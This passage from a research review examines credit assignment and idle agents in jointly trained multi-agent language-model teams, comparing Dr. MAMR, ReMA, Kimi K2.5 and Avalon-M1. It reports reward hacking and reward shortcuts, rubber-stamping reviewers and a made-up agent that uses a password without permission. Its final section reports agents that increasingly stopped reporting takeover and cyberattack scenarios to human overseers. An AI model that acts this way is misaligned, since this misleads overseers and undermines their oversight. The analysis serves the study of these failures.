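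Training produces only one continuation after each message, so a single value of $\Delta$ depends on how that continuation happened to turn out. Because generating more would take too much computation, the program averages $\Delta$ over similar messages. A small language model converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program groups messages whose similarity is at least 0.9. Zhang and colleagues call this measure "Shapley-inspired", but it averages over similar messages rather than sub-teams and doesn't measure the effect on the final answer.

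The formula also seems to have the wrong sign. If a message raises the probability of the next one from 0.4 to 0.8, $\Delta$ is $\ln 0.4-\ln 0.8=-0.69$. The program then adds the influence term with a positive weight, so the formulas as printed penalize influential messages. This may be a misprint, so the order of subtraction is worth checking before reimplementing the method. Even with the order reversed, the planner could earn a high influence score when the reasoner copies its message, because hiding that message makes the copy much less likely. Like the influence bonus in LAIES, this reward can therefore favour behaviour that doesn't help the team.

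Longer conversations can lead the reasoner to hold on to its own early mistakes, so the last change in Dr. MAMR lets it write a restart marker, discard its earlier replies and begin again from the planner's instructions. To judge a restart, the program hides the discarded replies and checks whether the final answer becomes more or less likely. When the answer is right, the restart gets +1 if hiding the replies makes the answer more likely and −1 if less likely. When the answer is wrong, the signs are reversed.

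After rescaling the influence score $C$ and the restart score $R$, the program combines them with the ordinary advantage:

$$A^{\text{step}}=A+0.1\,C+0.1\,R$$

The untrained model rarely restarted on its own, so Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on conversations in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty steps followed by a restart. In an earlier test, changing only the prompt of an already trained ReMA reasoner to allow restarts raised accuracy by about 8% on two benchmarks, AMC23 and Olympiad Bench. Some of the benefit of restarts may therefore have little to do with laziness.

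They also tried a more familiar remedy, in which a separate model rates each turn, but training collapsed after 30 steps. They attribute this to reward hacking, meaning that the agents found ways to get high ratings without reasoning well. The printed formula suggests another possible cause, because it adds the rating to the ratio between a turn's probability under the new weights and its probability under the old ones. The method stops reinforcing a turn once this ratio passes a limit, commonly 1.2. The ratio starts near 1, so adding a rating of 0.9 raises it to about 1.9. The turn then gets no reinforcement when the answer is right, but training still makes it less likely when the answer is wrong. If the program followed this formula, the collapse is weak evidence against rating individual turns.

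### What the repair achieved

Zhang and colleagues compared four versions on seven mathematics benchmarks. The single-agent version was trained with GRPO, which uses the same kind of group comparison as ReMA. The table shows average accuracy for three model sizes.

| Parameters | Untrained | Single agent, trained | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.63 | 45.70 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
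| 7 billion | 50.24 | 55.08 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14 billion | 55.41 | 58.05 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

Dr. MAMR has the highest average at every model size, but small benchmarks account for much of its lead. One problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME24, which has 30 problems, and 2.5 points on AMC23, which has 40. At 7B, Dr. MAMR solved one more AIME24 problem and three more AMC23 problems than the single agent, and these four problems account for nearly half of its 3.35-point lead. At 14B, six problems on the same two benchmarks account for more than half of the lead. At that size, the single agent scored higher than Dr. MAMR on MATH500 (80.6 to 80.4) and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (94.5 to 93.7).

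The comparison with ReMA also depends on how well ReMA was trained. Wan and colleagues found the opposite ranking at 7B, where single-turn ReMA averaged 53.09 and a single agent trained by reinforcement learning averaged 50.48. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ReMA's training reward fell to zero after about 150 steps at 7B and collapsed after 20 steps at 3B, while Dr. MAMR remained stable.

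This kind of collapse involves more than a lazy reasoner, because a planner that does all the work can still earn reward if the reasoner repeats its answer at the end. Once all attempts in a group score zero, every advantage is zero, so the team's score provides no training signal. ReMA is sensitive to length limits, so a fair comparison requires tuning those limits before attributing the collapse to laziness.

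Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time from the 7B version of Dr. MAMR and tested each variant on four benchmarks. The last two rows repeat the scores for the single agent and ReMA for comparison.

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | Olympiad Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Still divides by turns | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 45.0 |
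| No influence reward | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| No restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 | 47.2 |
| Single agent | 16.7 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 | 41.0 |

Accuracy fell most without the influence reward. Restoring the division by turns lowered the average by 5 points, but 70% of that drop comes from two AIME24 problems and three AMC23 problems. The 4.5-point drop on Olympiad Bench is better evidence because that benchmark is much larger. Without either the influence reward or the change to the division, the pair did worse on average than the single agent.

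These ablations report only accuracy, so they can't show which component kept the reasoner active. An engineer could test the proposed cause of laziness directly by training several ReMA pairs with the division by turns and several without it, then comparing the reasoners' removal scores.

### Other explanations for the silence

The planner may be doing the reasoner's job. Both agents have the same weights, so a planner that can solve the problem hardly needs the reasoner until the final answer. In their single-turn experiments, Wan and colleagues deducted a full point from the planner's reward if it wrote an explicit final answer, but the multi-turn reward they describe has no such penalty. In the ELLIPSE example, the planner had written out the solution before the reasoner could contribute.

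The prompt experiment fits this explanation as well as it fits laziness in the reasoner. The revised prompts instructed the reasoner never to leave a blank and the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner. Testing the two instructions separately could distinguish the explanations. If the reasoner becomes active when only the planner's prompt changes, the planner had been taking over its work.

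Length limits could also favour short conversations. Multi-turn ReMA stops an attempt and gives it zero reward if the latest message is too long. A reasoner avoids this risk by writing nothing, so blank replies could get a higher average reward than detailed ones, even if the detailed ones were more often correct when they fitted within the limit. If this is why the reasoner stops contributing, raising the limit should make it more active.

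*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation for why training such teams is unstable. Specialized agents may receive rewards in different ranges, so comparing them all with one common average produces misleading signals. The paper's method calculates a separate average for each agent. This mismatch is less likely to explain the silent reasoner in multi-turn ReMA, where both agents get the same score and take alternate turns, but it could matter once an engineer adds a reward or penalty for one role.

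### Passive members in other small groups

Planners can also stop contributing. In one experiment, Wan and colleagues let the planner split the problem up, rewrite it or leave the plan empty. A planner with 1 billion parameters soon left the plan empty almost every time, which they attribute to penalties for invalid formatting. If only the planner is penalized, its empty plans are closer to free-riding than the reasoner's blanks are. A planner with 8 billion parameters learned to vary its choice with the difficulty of the problem.

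Agents can also swap roles without either becoming passive. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues rewarded the planner when the reasoner's answers agreed with one another, whether or not they were right. The planner began writing full solutions, and the reasoner began checking them. One typical checking phrase became 30 times as common as under the ordinary reward. An auditor who looked only for original calculations might call the reasoner lazy, even though its checks could catch the planner's mistakes.

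Joint training on a shared reward doesn't always silence an agent. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) describes MAPoRL, in which several models answer a question, discuss it and receive a shared reward for both the answers and the discussion. Collaboration improved with more rounds of discussion when the models had trained together. Because the reward covers the discussion, a silent agent might lower the team's reward even when the final answer is right. The same paper describes a debate method that learns to give the models different roles, because separately prompted models tend to become redundant.

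A debater can write a lot and still be redundant. *Understanding Bias Reinforcement in LLM Agents Debate* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues) argues that debaters built on the same model lack diverse perspectives and can reinforce its biases. A copy that rewords a teammate's mistake adds nothing, but counting blank messages or measuring the team's accuracy would not reveal this.

Some quiet agents may never have learned to share what they know. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) tested agents on joint decisions in which they saw only part of the relevant information. The agents were unreliable, and according to the paper, the causes included weak reasoning and mathematics as well as a failure to exchange and combine enough information. Rewarding longer messages would do little to help if an agent can't tell which of its facts matter.

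The fault may also lie with the agent that receives the message. *Precise but Uncoupled* reports that in teams solving mathematics problems, a reviewer's precision doesn't guarantee that its teammates will use its criticism. A precise reviewer whose teammates ignore it would have a low influence score and a removal score near zero, just like a lazy one. To tell the two apart, an engineer can replace the reviewer's message with a correction known to be right. If the final answer stays wrong, the teammates need retraining before anyone can judge the reviewer.

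## Larger teams of language models trained on one score

Tracing a right answer back to the agents that produced it is much harder with nine agents working for hours, or a hundred working at once, than with two. In response, Kimi K2.5's developers trained only a coordinator and left its helpers unchanged, while Avalon-M1's researchers trained every agent on the same signal.

### Training only the coordinator

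Kimi K2.5 is an open language model from Moonshot AI. For a large task, it can create up to 100 helpers, give each a part of the work and combine their results. Its successor, K2.6, raises the limit to 300, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*.

The model's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives two reasons for training only the coordinator. A helper can do poor work even when the final answer is right, or good work when it is wrong, so a shared score is an unreliable basis for training any one helper. The developers also expected training to be unstable if all the agents learned at once. The helpers are therefore earlier versions of the model with fixed weights, and the coordinator receives their replies as information from its environment, much like search results.

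Freezing the helpers prevents them from learning to be lazy, but also from getting better at their jobs. The coordinator may still learn to stop using them. In its announcement of the model, Kimi calls this "serial collapse" and describes it as a common failure. The helpers are then idle but not lazy, because no change in their own policies would bring them any work. One likely cause, as in the football example, is that delegating gives worse results than working alone until the coordinator has learned to divide tasks well, so it delegates less and gets less practice.

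To prevent this, the developers add two terms to the score for the task, $r_{\text{perf}}$:

$$r=\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards the coordinator for creating helpers. On its own, it would encourage the coordinator to create many helpers with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards the coordinator when helpers complete their subtasks. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fall to zero during training, which leaves only the task score.

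The second term discourages impossible subtasks more than pointless ones, since a helper can easily complete a trivial subtask or repeat a teammate's work. Once the weights reach zero, the coordinator gets no extra reward for creating pointless helpers, but it may keep creating them if they don't lower the task score.

The developers also limit how long the team may take, measured in critical steps:

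$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

In each stage $t$, the coordinator takes $S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ steps, usually one, and the team then waits for the slowest helper. Suppose the task is to read 40 documents, at one step each. A coordinator working alone needs 40 steps. If four helpers read ten documents each, the task takes 11 critical steps. If one helper reads 37 documents and the other three read one each, it takes 38.

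*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes this measure as a penalty on fake parallel work. But if the coordinator creates four more helpers in parallel to reread the same documents, the task still takes 11 critical steps. The extra helpers neither raise nor lower the reward, but the operator pays for twice as much reading. An auditor should therefore also check the total number of steps or tokens.

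The full system scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, compared with 60.6% for K2.5 working alone. But the lone model reached 74.9% when it discarded old material as its context filled up, cutting the system's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. On WideSearch, which tests collecting many facts, the system scored 79.0% and the lone model 72.7%. The system also reached a given WideSearch score 3 to 4.5 times faster. These results show that delegation can work well, but not how many of the helpers were needed.

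A later benchmark, *SwarmBench* (2026), suggests that some were not. It tests several models as coordinators, measuring the average number of helpers each runs at once and the time saved over running the same work in sequence. K2.5 ran the most helpers at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The paper attributes time savings to how well the coordinator avoids waiting and repeated work.

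### Training every member on one score

*Avalon-M1* takes the opposite approach. Researchers at the company General Reasoning started from an open model with 120 billion parameters, fine-tuned it on 38,374 examples from another model, and then trained it by reinforcement learning in 147 environments, including software projects, trading and scientific research.

At the start of a task, a chief agent reads the instructions, decides which roles it needs and hires up to eight specialists. All the agents share the same weights and differ only in their prompts and in what they have seen. They work on shared files and communicate through a message board, and each can read the full record of what any teammate has done.

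The program adds up all the rewards the agents earned during an attempt, without discounting later ones. As in ReMA, it makes 16 attempts at each task, compares their totals and uses flat credit, so a specialist that contributed nothing to a successful attempt gets the same credit as its teammates.

A shared score gives agents no reason to work in parallel if one agent could earn the same score by working longer. *Avalon-M1* therefore sets a time limit, which rises from two hours to just over five during training, and favours tasks where partial progress earns reward. Suppose a program has to pass ten tests and each takes an hour's work. With a two-hour limit, one agent can get the program to pass two tests, while four agents working separately can get it to pass eight. Time spent on hiring and messages counts towards the limit, so the team also has a reason to keep both short.

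Three smaller rules affect how an auditor should interpret the results. The first is a penalty for hiring fewer than the maximum of eight specialists, which has the same purpose as Kimi's reward for creating helpers. Because of this penalty, a full team is no evidence that the task needed eight specialists. If four would do just as well, the chief agent can avoid the penalty by hiring four more and giving them little to do.

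In tasks where a team can lose points, such as trading, a team that does nothing scores zero, which may beat teams that tried and lost money. Training could therefore reinforce inaction. To counter this, the program in several of these environments discards attempts that earned nothing. This discourages whole teams from idling, but it doesn't affect an idle specialist whose teammates earned something.

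Agents also lose points for faulty tool calls, with the penalty set per token of the faulty turn. If the program penalizes only the agent that made the call, an agent can avoid the penalty by calling no tools. The penalty may be too small to matter, but an engineer who finds an idle specialist should check whether the specialist becomes more active without it.

Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks that the team had not trained on rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average includes single agents as well as teams of several sizes, so part of the gain may come from better individual work. A more direct test of teamwork compares the trained model working alone with the same model working as a chief agent and eight specialists. The team scored 3.6 percentage points higher on average. It did better on 12 benchmarks and worse on four: two sets of programming tasks, one of mathematics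 problems, and one of long research and engineering problems. Two benchmarks, olympiad proofs and professional work, account for more than half of the team's average lead.

Training may have favoured the team in this comparison. About 90% of the training tokens came from team attempts, and the researchers didn't have enough computing power to train a single-agent version to the same extent, which might have narrowed the gap. However, two other models using the same tools scored on average 2.7 and 5.2 points lower as teams than alone. The researchers warn that those models may have been unfamiliar with the tools.

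### How much the extra tokens explain

A team of nine agents writes far more tokens than a single agent, so it might do better just by using more computation. *Avalon-M1* tests this by comparing the team with two alternatives. In one, a single agent must keep working until it has written as many tokens as the team. In the other, eight agents each attempt the task without communicating, and a copy of the model picks one of their answers. The table shows scores in percent on five benchmarks. The BrowseComp scores are from an internal version of the test, so they aren't comparable with Kimi's.

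| Task | One agent | Up to 2 hires | Up to 4 hires | Up to 8 hires | One agent, as many tokens as 8 hires | Best pick from 8 separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Web search (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Hard software repairs | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
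| Command-line tasks | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

The researchers ran both alternatives, the single agent with extra tokens and the separate agents, on 14 benchmarks. On the 11 where the team of eight hires beat the ordinary single agent, the single agent with extra tokens recovered about four fifths of the gain. This comparison favours the team because it includes only benchmarks the team won. Across all 14, the team was only 0.4 points ahead of the single agent with extra tokens and less than a point ahead of the separate agents, based on the reported scores.

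The team's clearer advantage is speed. It reached similar scores about three times as fast as the single agent with extra tokens and nearly twice as fast as the separate agents. The calculation of these times assumes fixed processing speeds, so that a busy server doesn't distort the comparison.

The results for individual tasks give better evidence about idle members than the averages do. On the web-search test, the team finished sooner than the ordinary single agent and scored 8.7 points more, while extra tokens raised the single agent's score by only 1.4 points. This would be hard to explain if the chief agent did all the useful work, so at least some specialists probably contributed. But eight separate agents did even better, which suggests that the benefit came from searching in several places rather than from working together. On professional work, by contrast, the team beat the separate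 agents by 11.8 points, as one would expect if the work has to be divided.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), from Stanford University, makes a stricter comparison. It gives a single agent and a team the same budget of reasoning tokens, which the team has to divide among its agents. Tran and Kiela tested four models on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. They used five team designs, none of which they trained. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for the single agent and three of the designs.

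| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single agent | Agents in sequence | Four roles in parallel | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

The teams beat the single agent only at 100 tokens, a budget that Tran and Kiela say is too small to produce useful reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, the gap between the single agent and the better teams almost disappears, possibly because the single agent hardly improves beyond 1,000. When four agents split 10,000 tokens, each gets 2,500, which is enough to answer most of the questions it could answer with more. In the design with four roles, two of the agents independently try to answer the whole question, so either could have a removal score near zero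 without being lazy.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything the single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that a team writes from the same material. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, states that

$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Intuitively, an agent that can read $C$ could always write the messages itself and then do whatever the team would have done with them. The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it reads, which real models don't do with long or confusing texts. When the researchers replaced 70% of the words in the text with random ones, agents working in sequence did better than a single agent. With 30% replaced, the single agent did better.

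The theorem also doesn't cover helpers that find new information, because they don't write their messages from $C$ alone. Tran and Kiela leave tools out of their study, so their result is compatible with the gains that Kimi and *Avalon-M1* report on web search.

Their error analysis shows how a useful agent can look useless. Of 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 right alone but wrong as a team, and 72 wrong alone but right as a team. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. Without the agent that found it, the team would still be wrong, so on those questions that agent would seem to have contributed nothing, even though the agent that needs fixing is the one that combines the answers.

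### Output per agent as the team grows

In *Avalon-M1*, teams outscored the single agent on average across the 16 benchmarks, by 4.0 points with up to two hires, 4.5 with four and 3.6 with eight. Going from four hires to eight lowered the average by about a point. In a betting test, the single agent lost 4% of its money and the largest team lost 23%.

These figures work like a removal test for a group of agents, except that the chief agent knows the limit on team size before it plans, so it can give a smaller team different roles. The figures show how raising the limit changes the score, which may not match the contribution of any particular member. A higher limit could lower the score because the new members idle or repeat each other's work, or because the rest of the team spends too long talking to them.

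*Avalon-M1* measured how much time agents spent coordinating on long tasks. Communication and management took up 12% of their working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. This share grew more slowly than the number of teammates, closer to what would happen in a team that communicates mostly through a central member. If every agent had to talk to every other, it would grow in proportion to the number of teammates. Attempts with very little or very much coordination scored below average. In the best attempts by large teams, agents spent 15–20% of their time coordinating, compared with an average of 30%. Too much communication may lower a team's score, but teams also have more to discuss when they are in trouble.

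The amount of code that teams wrote grew much more slowly than their size, in proportion to $N^{0.41}$ for $N$ specialists. By this formula, eight specialists produce 2.35 times as much code as one, or about 29% as much per specialist. Coordination explains only part of this drop, because nine agents that spend 70% of their time on the task still have about 3.6 times as much time for it as two agents that spend 88%. Part of it also arises because $N$ excludes the chief agent, but even if the chief wrote as much as each specialist and nobody slowed down, a team of nine would write 4.5 times as much as a team of two.

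This still doesn't prove that agents loaf in large teams. Many of the tasks were to rebuild an existing program, which takes a limited amount of code no matter how many agents work on it. Output grew in proportion to $N^{0.66}$ where the task left more room for different approaches, compared with $N^{0.31}$ where the target was fixed. As training went on, teams also gave more of the coding to a lead engineer and hired more specialists to check it, who may do their job well without writing any code.

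Evidence from other systems is similarly hard to interpret. *Avalon-M1* cites tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of up to a hundred agents, where larger teams scored higher but with diminishing gains. It also cites a comparison of 260 set-ups in which teamwork helped less as the single agent got stronger. Both findings would be expected even if every agent worked as hard as it could. Output per agent can also fall without any agent doing less if the agents' contributions are highly correlated, as was found earlier for language models in debates.

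*Avalon-M1* counts what individual agents do, but its main text has no removal scores or other estimates of what each specialist added to the result. In software teams, the lead engineer made twice as many calls to production tools as the other specialists and used 6.5% of its calls for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. The paper acknowledges that the effect of each organizational habit, such as checking one another's work, remains unresolved. Its results therefore show that flat credit can train a useful team of nine, but not whether every member is useful.

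An engineer could test whether a specialist contributes by letting the chief agent hire as usual, then blocking that specialist's messages and file changes for the rest of the task. The first version of the test should stop the chief from hiring a replacement, and a second should allow it. If blocking the specialist lowers the team's score only in the first version, the specialist does useful work that other agents could take over. Each task can last for hours, so it makes sense to begin with the roles that write and send the least.

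The team reward also needs checking. The researchers found problems in nearly all the public environments they used, including ways to earn reward without doing the task properly. If one agent finds such a shortcut, its idle teammates share the reward.

### Cooperation at a private cost

The Avalon agents became more helpful to each other during training. The share of attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to about 60%. Under a team reward, though, an agent loses nothing by helping as long as the team gains from it. The researchers also had versions of the model saved at different points in training play games in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff or carries a risk.

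In the public goods game, each agent can keep its points or put them into a pool that benefits everyone. Agents contributed about half of their points at training step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half again by step 200. They started games generously at every stage of training, but no agent contributed in the final round in 23% of games at step 100 and 71% of games from step 150 onwards.

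When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. Cooperation in this game therefore depended much more on punishment than on how long the model had trained with a collective reward. Punishment makes keeping points less rewarding, so high contributions don't show that the agents care about the group.

Another game divided eight agents into two teams. Agents could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, use them against the other team or put them into a shared pool that helped all eight. At training step 50, they spent 56% of their tokens on harming the other team. This fell to about 2% by step 150 and was 10–12% near the end of training. The agents mostly kept the freed tokens or gave them to their own team, and the shared pool never received more than 1% of tokens.

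The stag hunt tests trust more than generosity. Agents earn the most if at least six of the eight choose the stag, but each can choose the hare instead and be sure of a smaller reward. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. In their reasoning, the agents referred more often to the safety of the sure reward, but not to self-interest. An agent that expects the hunt to fail does best by choosing the hare, so this is a failure to coordinate rather than free-riding.

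Some results were positive. In a shared fishery, agents asked for no more than 1.06 times the sustainable catch, and the fish never ran out. In a survival story, two of eight crew members had to give up their lives so that the others had enough air. Enough of them did so in all 270 games up to step 190. But at step 200, the air ran out in two of 30 games because most of those chosen by lot refused and nobody took their place.

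Training on a collective reward therefore didn't make these agents generally public-spirited. This fits the distinction between laziness and free-riding, since an agent trained on a team reward gets no practice in accepting a loss that only it bears. We can't tell from the games whether the collective reward caused the declines, because the results come from a single training run and the researchers trained no comparable model on individual rewards. Even so, an operator who plans to charge each agent for its own tokens shouldn't assume that agents trained on a shared score will keep cooperating.

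## Holding each agent in a team to account

A team score can hide an agent that failed at its job, because it doesn't separate what the agent caused, how much effort it made, whether it did what its role required, and which person or company is responsible for the agent.

A removal test gives a rough measure of what an agent caused. A log of its tokens, tool calls and opened files shows its effort. To judge whether the agent did its duty, an auditor needs a written description of its role and a situation in which that role requires it to act. Who is responsible for the agent depends on contracts, permissions and the law, which can't be learned by testing the agent. The table shows four made-up members of a software team.

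| Agent | Improved the result | Made an effort | Did its duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve that stands ready while nothing fails | No | No | Yes |
| Reviewer that reads every file and approves them all, faulty or not | No | Yes | No |
| Programmer that fixes the product with a password it had no permission to use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tester whose one short message stops a faulty release | Yes | Little | Yes |

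The company that runs the team may have to answer to its customers for all four.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) approaches the problem through principal–agent theory, the study of delegating to someone who may have different interests and whose actions can't be fully observed. It proposes judging delegated agents against their mandate rather than by task success alone. The programmer with the password fails by that standard, even though the product works.

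### The reviewer that approves everything

A reviewer that approves everything harms the team only when a fault gets through. Suppose 1% of a writer's work contains a serious fault. The team succeeds on 99% of tasks if the reviewer approves everything, and on 99.8% if the reviewer catches 80% of the faults and the writer fixes them. An auditor would need about 740 tasks with each reviewer for that 0.8-point gap to equal two standard errors.

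Training has the same difficulty. ReMA and *Avalon-M1* compare 16 attempts at each task. If faults occur independently, 85% of such groups contain no fault. Every attempt in those groups succeeds even if the reviewer approves everything without checking, so every advantage is zero and the reviewer learns nothing about checking.

The score may even favour blind approval. Suppose the careful reviewer also rejects 2% of correct work, and each wrongly rejected piece misses its deadline and counts as a failure. The team's success rate then falls to 97.8%, below the 99% it gets with blind approval. A reviewer that approves everything isn't lazy in this case, because checking this way would lower the score. The score is wrong if a missed fault does the operator more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected piece.

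The removal test can also mislead when nothing can be released without the reviewer's approval. Replacing the reviewer with an agent that does nothing then blocks every release, so even a reviewer that approves everything without checking will look indispensable. The auditor should instead replace the reviewer with a program that approves everything.

Counting reviews doesn't show whether they are any good. In *Avalon-M1*, the share of teams with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67% during training. Any message that evaluated a teammate's work and gave a verdict counted as a review, whether or not the verdict was right. In one review, a verifier recomputed 30 cases and found that a design's score was 0.00148, not 0.167681 as a teammate had reported. In another, a chemistry specialist wrongly corrected a teammate who had read a molecule's structure properly.

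### An audit with planted faults

An auditor can learn more from fewer tasks by planting faults and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 2 of 40, its estimated detection rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%. In that case, 40 faults are enough to rule out a detection rate of 50% for such faults.

The auditor also has to mix in clean work and count false alarms. If the reviewer catches a share $d$ of the faults and rejects a share $f$ of the clean work, its approval changes the odds that a piece is faulty as follows:

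$$\text{odds after approval}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

If the reviewer rejects clean and faulty work at the same 5% rate, the fraction is 1 and the reviewer's approval carries no information. The table assumes that 10% of all work is faulty.

| Faults caught | Clean work rejected | Faulty share of approved work | Clean share of rejected work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 9.5% | 0% |
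| 5% | 5% | 10.0% | 90% |
| 5% | 30% | 13.1% | 98% |
| 80% | 5% | 2.3% | 36% |
| 95% | 60% | 1.4% | 85% |

In the third row, approved work is more likely to be faulty than work nobody has reviewed. In the last row, approvals are fairly reliable, but most rejections are mistakes.

If the reviewer that caught 2 of 40 faults also rejected none of 40 clean pieces, that would be weak evidence of any skill, because two random rejections would both fall on faulty pieces about a quarter of the time. Even if its true detection rate were 17%, the share of faulty work would fall only from 10% before review to 8.4% among approved pieces.

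An audit of AI reviewers needs to count false alarms as well as missed faults, because a reviewer that rejected everything without reading it would miss none. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often reject correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests reviewers of code that describes computer chips, reports that they rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct work. The reviewers in these tests aren't passive, but counting only missed faults wouldn't reliably distinguish them from one that is.

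The planted faults need to resemble real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, artificial bugs hid the reviewers' misses, and errors in the answer key made the reviewers appear to have a blind spot they didn't have. The paper recommends using real defects where possible and measuring both kinds of error on matched items. The auditor should also keep the reviewer from learning which tasks are tests, and remove every planted fault before the work is released.

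Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different faults. Two reviewers that each catch 80% of faults will together catch 96% if their misses are independent, but only 80% if they miss the same ones. *The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that a model family may overlook the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write. It adds that an unsure model may approve code without mentioning its doubts, and recommends training reviewers to answer "I don't know".

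Many agents can also agree on something false. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a nonexistent security flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software, even though some had been assigned to argue against it. Where possible, a reviewer should therefore run a test rather than ask for another opinion.

### Who checks the monitor

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz considered the same problem for human teams in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). When two people lift cargo into a truck together, the weight loaded doesn't show how much each lifted. A person who does less is spared all of that effort but bears only part of the resulting loss, so both have a reason to shirk. A specialist who watches the workers can reduce shirking, but may shirk too.

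Alchian and Demsetz proposed giving the monitor whatever income remains after everyone else has been paid, so that a monitor who watches badly loses their own money. The monitor also needs the power to observe the workers, change their contracts, and replace individual members without ending everyone else's contract. Alchian and Demsetz define the owner of a classical firm as someone who holds these rights and can sell them.

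The measurement problem applies to trained agents too, but they have a motive to shirk only if each is penalized for its own effort. The proposed remedy, giving the reviewer an owner's stake in the result, also does less for agents. A reviewer that receives the full team reward already has that stake, but it may still approve everything because it never learned to find faults. If the score leaves out the harm from missed faults, a larger stake only strengthens the reviewer's incentive to approve.

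Agents are in some ways easier to observe than people, since a system like *Avalon-M1* lets them read each other's full records. But Alchian and Demsetz noted that watching works better for dock workers than for lawyers, whose visible activity shows little about the quality of their work. Reviewing is closer to a lawyer's work, because a record may show that a reviewer opened a file and wrote three paragraphs about it, but not whether the reviewer would have noticed a fault.

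The chief agent in *Avalon-M1* has some of the monitor's powers. It can hire and fire specialists, and at the end of a task it has to describe what each one delivered and score it from 0 to 10. These scores don't change the training signal. Since the chief shares its weights with the specialists, it may also share their blind spots. Before relying on the chief's scores, an engineer could compare them with removal scores.

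In the firm, nobody needs to watch the monitor, because the monitor's own income depends on watching well. An AI monitor can be copied and rerun, so the operator can test it on work where the right verdict is already known. For example, the operator can give it the same file with and without a fault, whereas a human reviewer would notice the repetition.

### Agents that refuse but don't report

Some duties require an agent to alert someone outside the team. *Avalon-M1* tests this in three scenarios at ten points in training, with 30 runs of each scenario at each point. In the first, agents can take control away from a human committee or report a concern to an independent inspector. In the second, engineers can refuse to sign a doctored safety report and also tell the regulator. In the third, agents can alert the evaluation team when other agents press them to join a cyberattack that would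 help solve an evaluation task.

| Scenario | Refusal of the harmful act | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | No agent took control | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs |
| Doctored safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined the attack | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |

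In the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, reporting fell early and stayed low. In the safety-report scenario, it fell to 36–38% around steps 165–170, returned to 68% by step 190 and then dropped again. The net change in that scenario isn't statistically significant.

The agents mostly still recognized the problem. Up to step 180, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97–100% of the cyberattack runs, although this fell to 70% by step 200. An auditor who checked only for harmful acts would have found almost none throughout, even as the team became less likely to warn humans.

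The researchers suggest that agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded them for telling anyone outside the team, but they say their experiments don't isolate this cause. The results come from the same single training run as the cooperation games. The earliest test was at step 50, so the results don't show how the model behaved before reinforcement learning. *Avalon-M1* also cites a study in which single agents reported wrongdoing less when tasks were more complex or when they had other options, so a shared reward may not be necessary for the effect.

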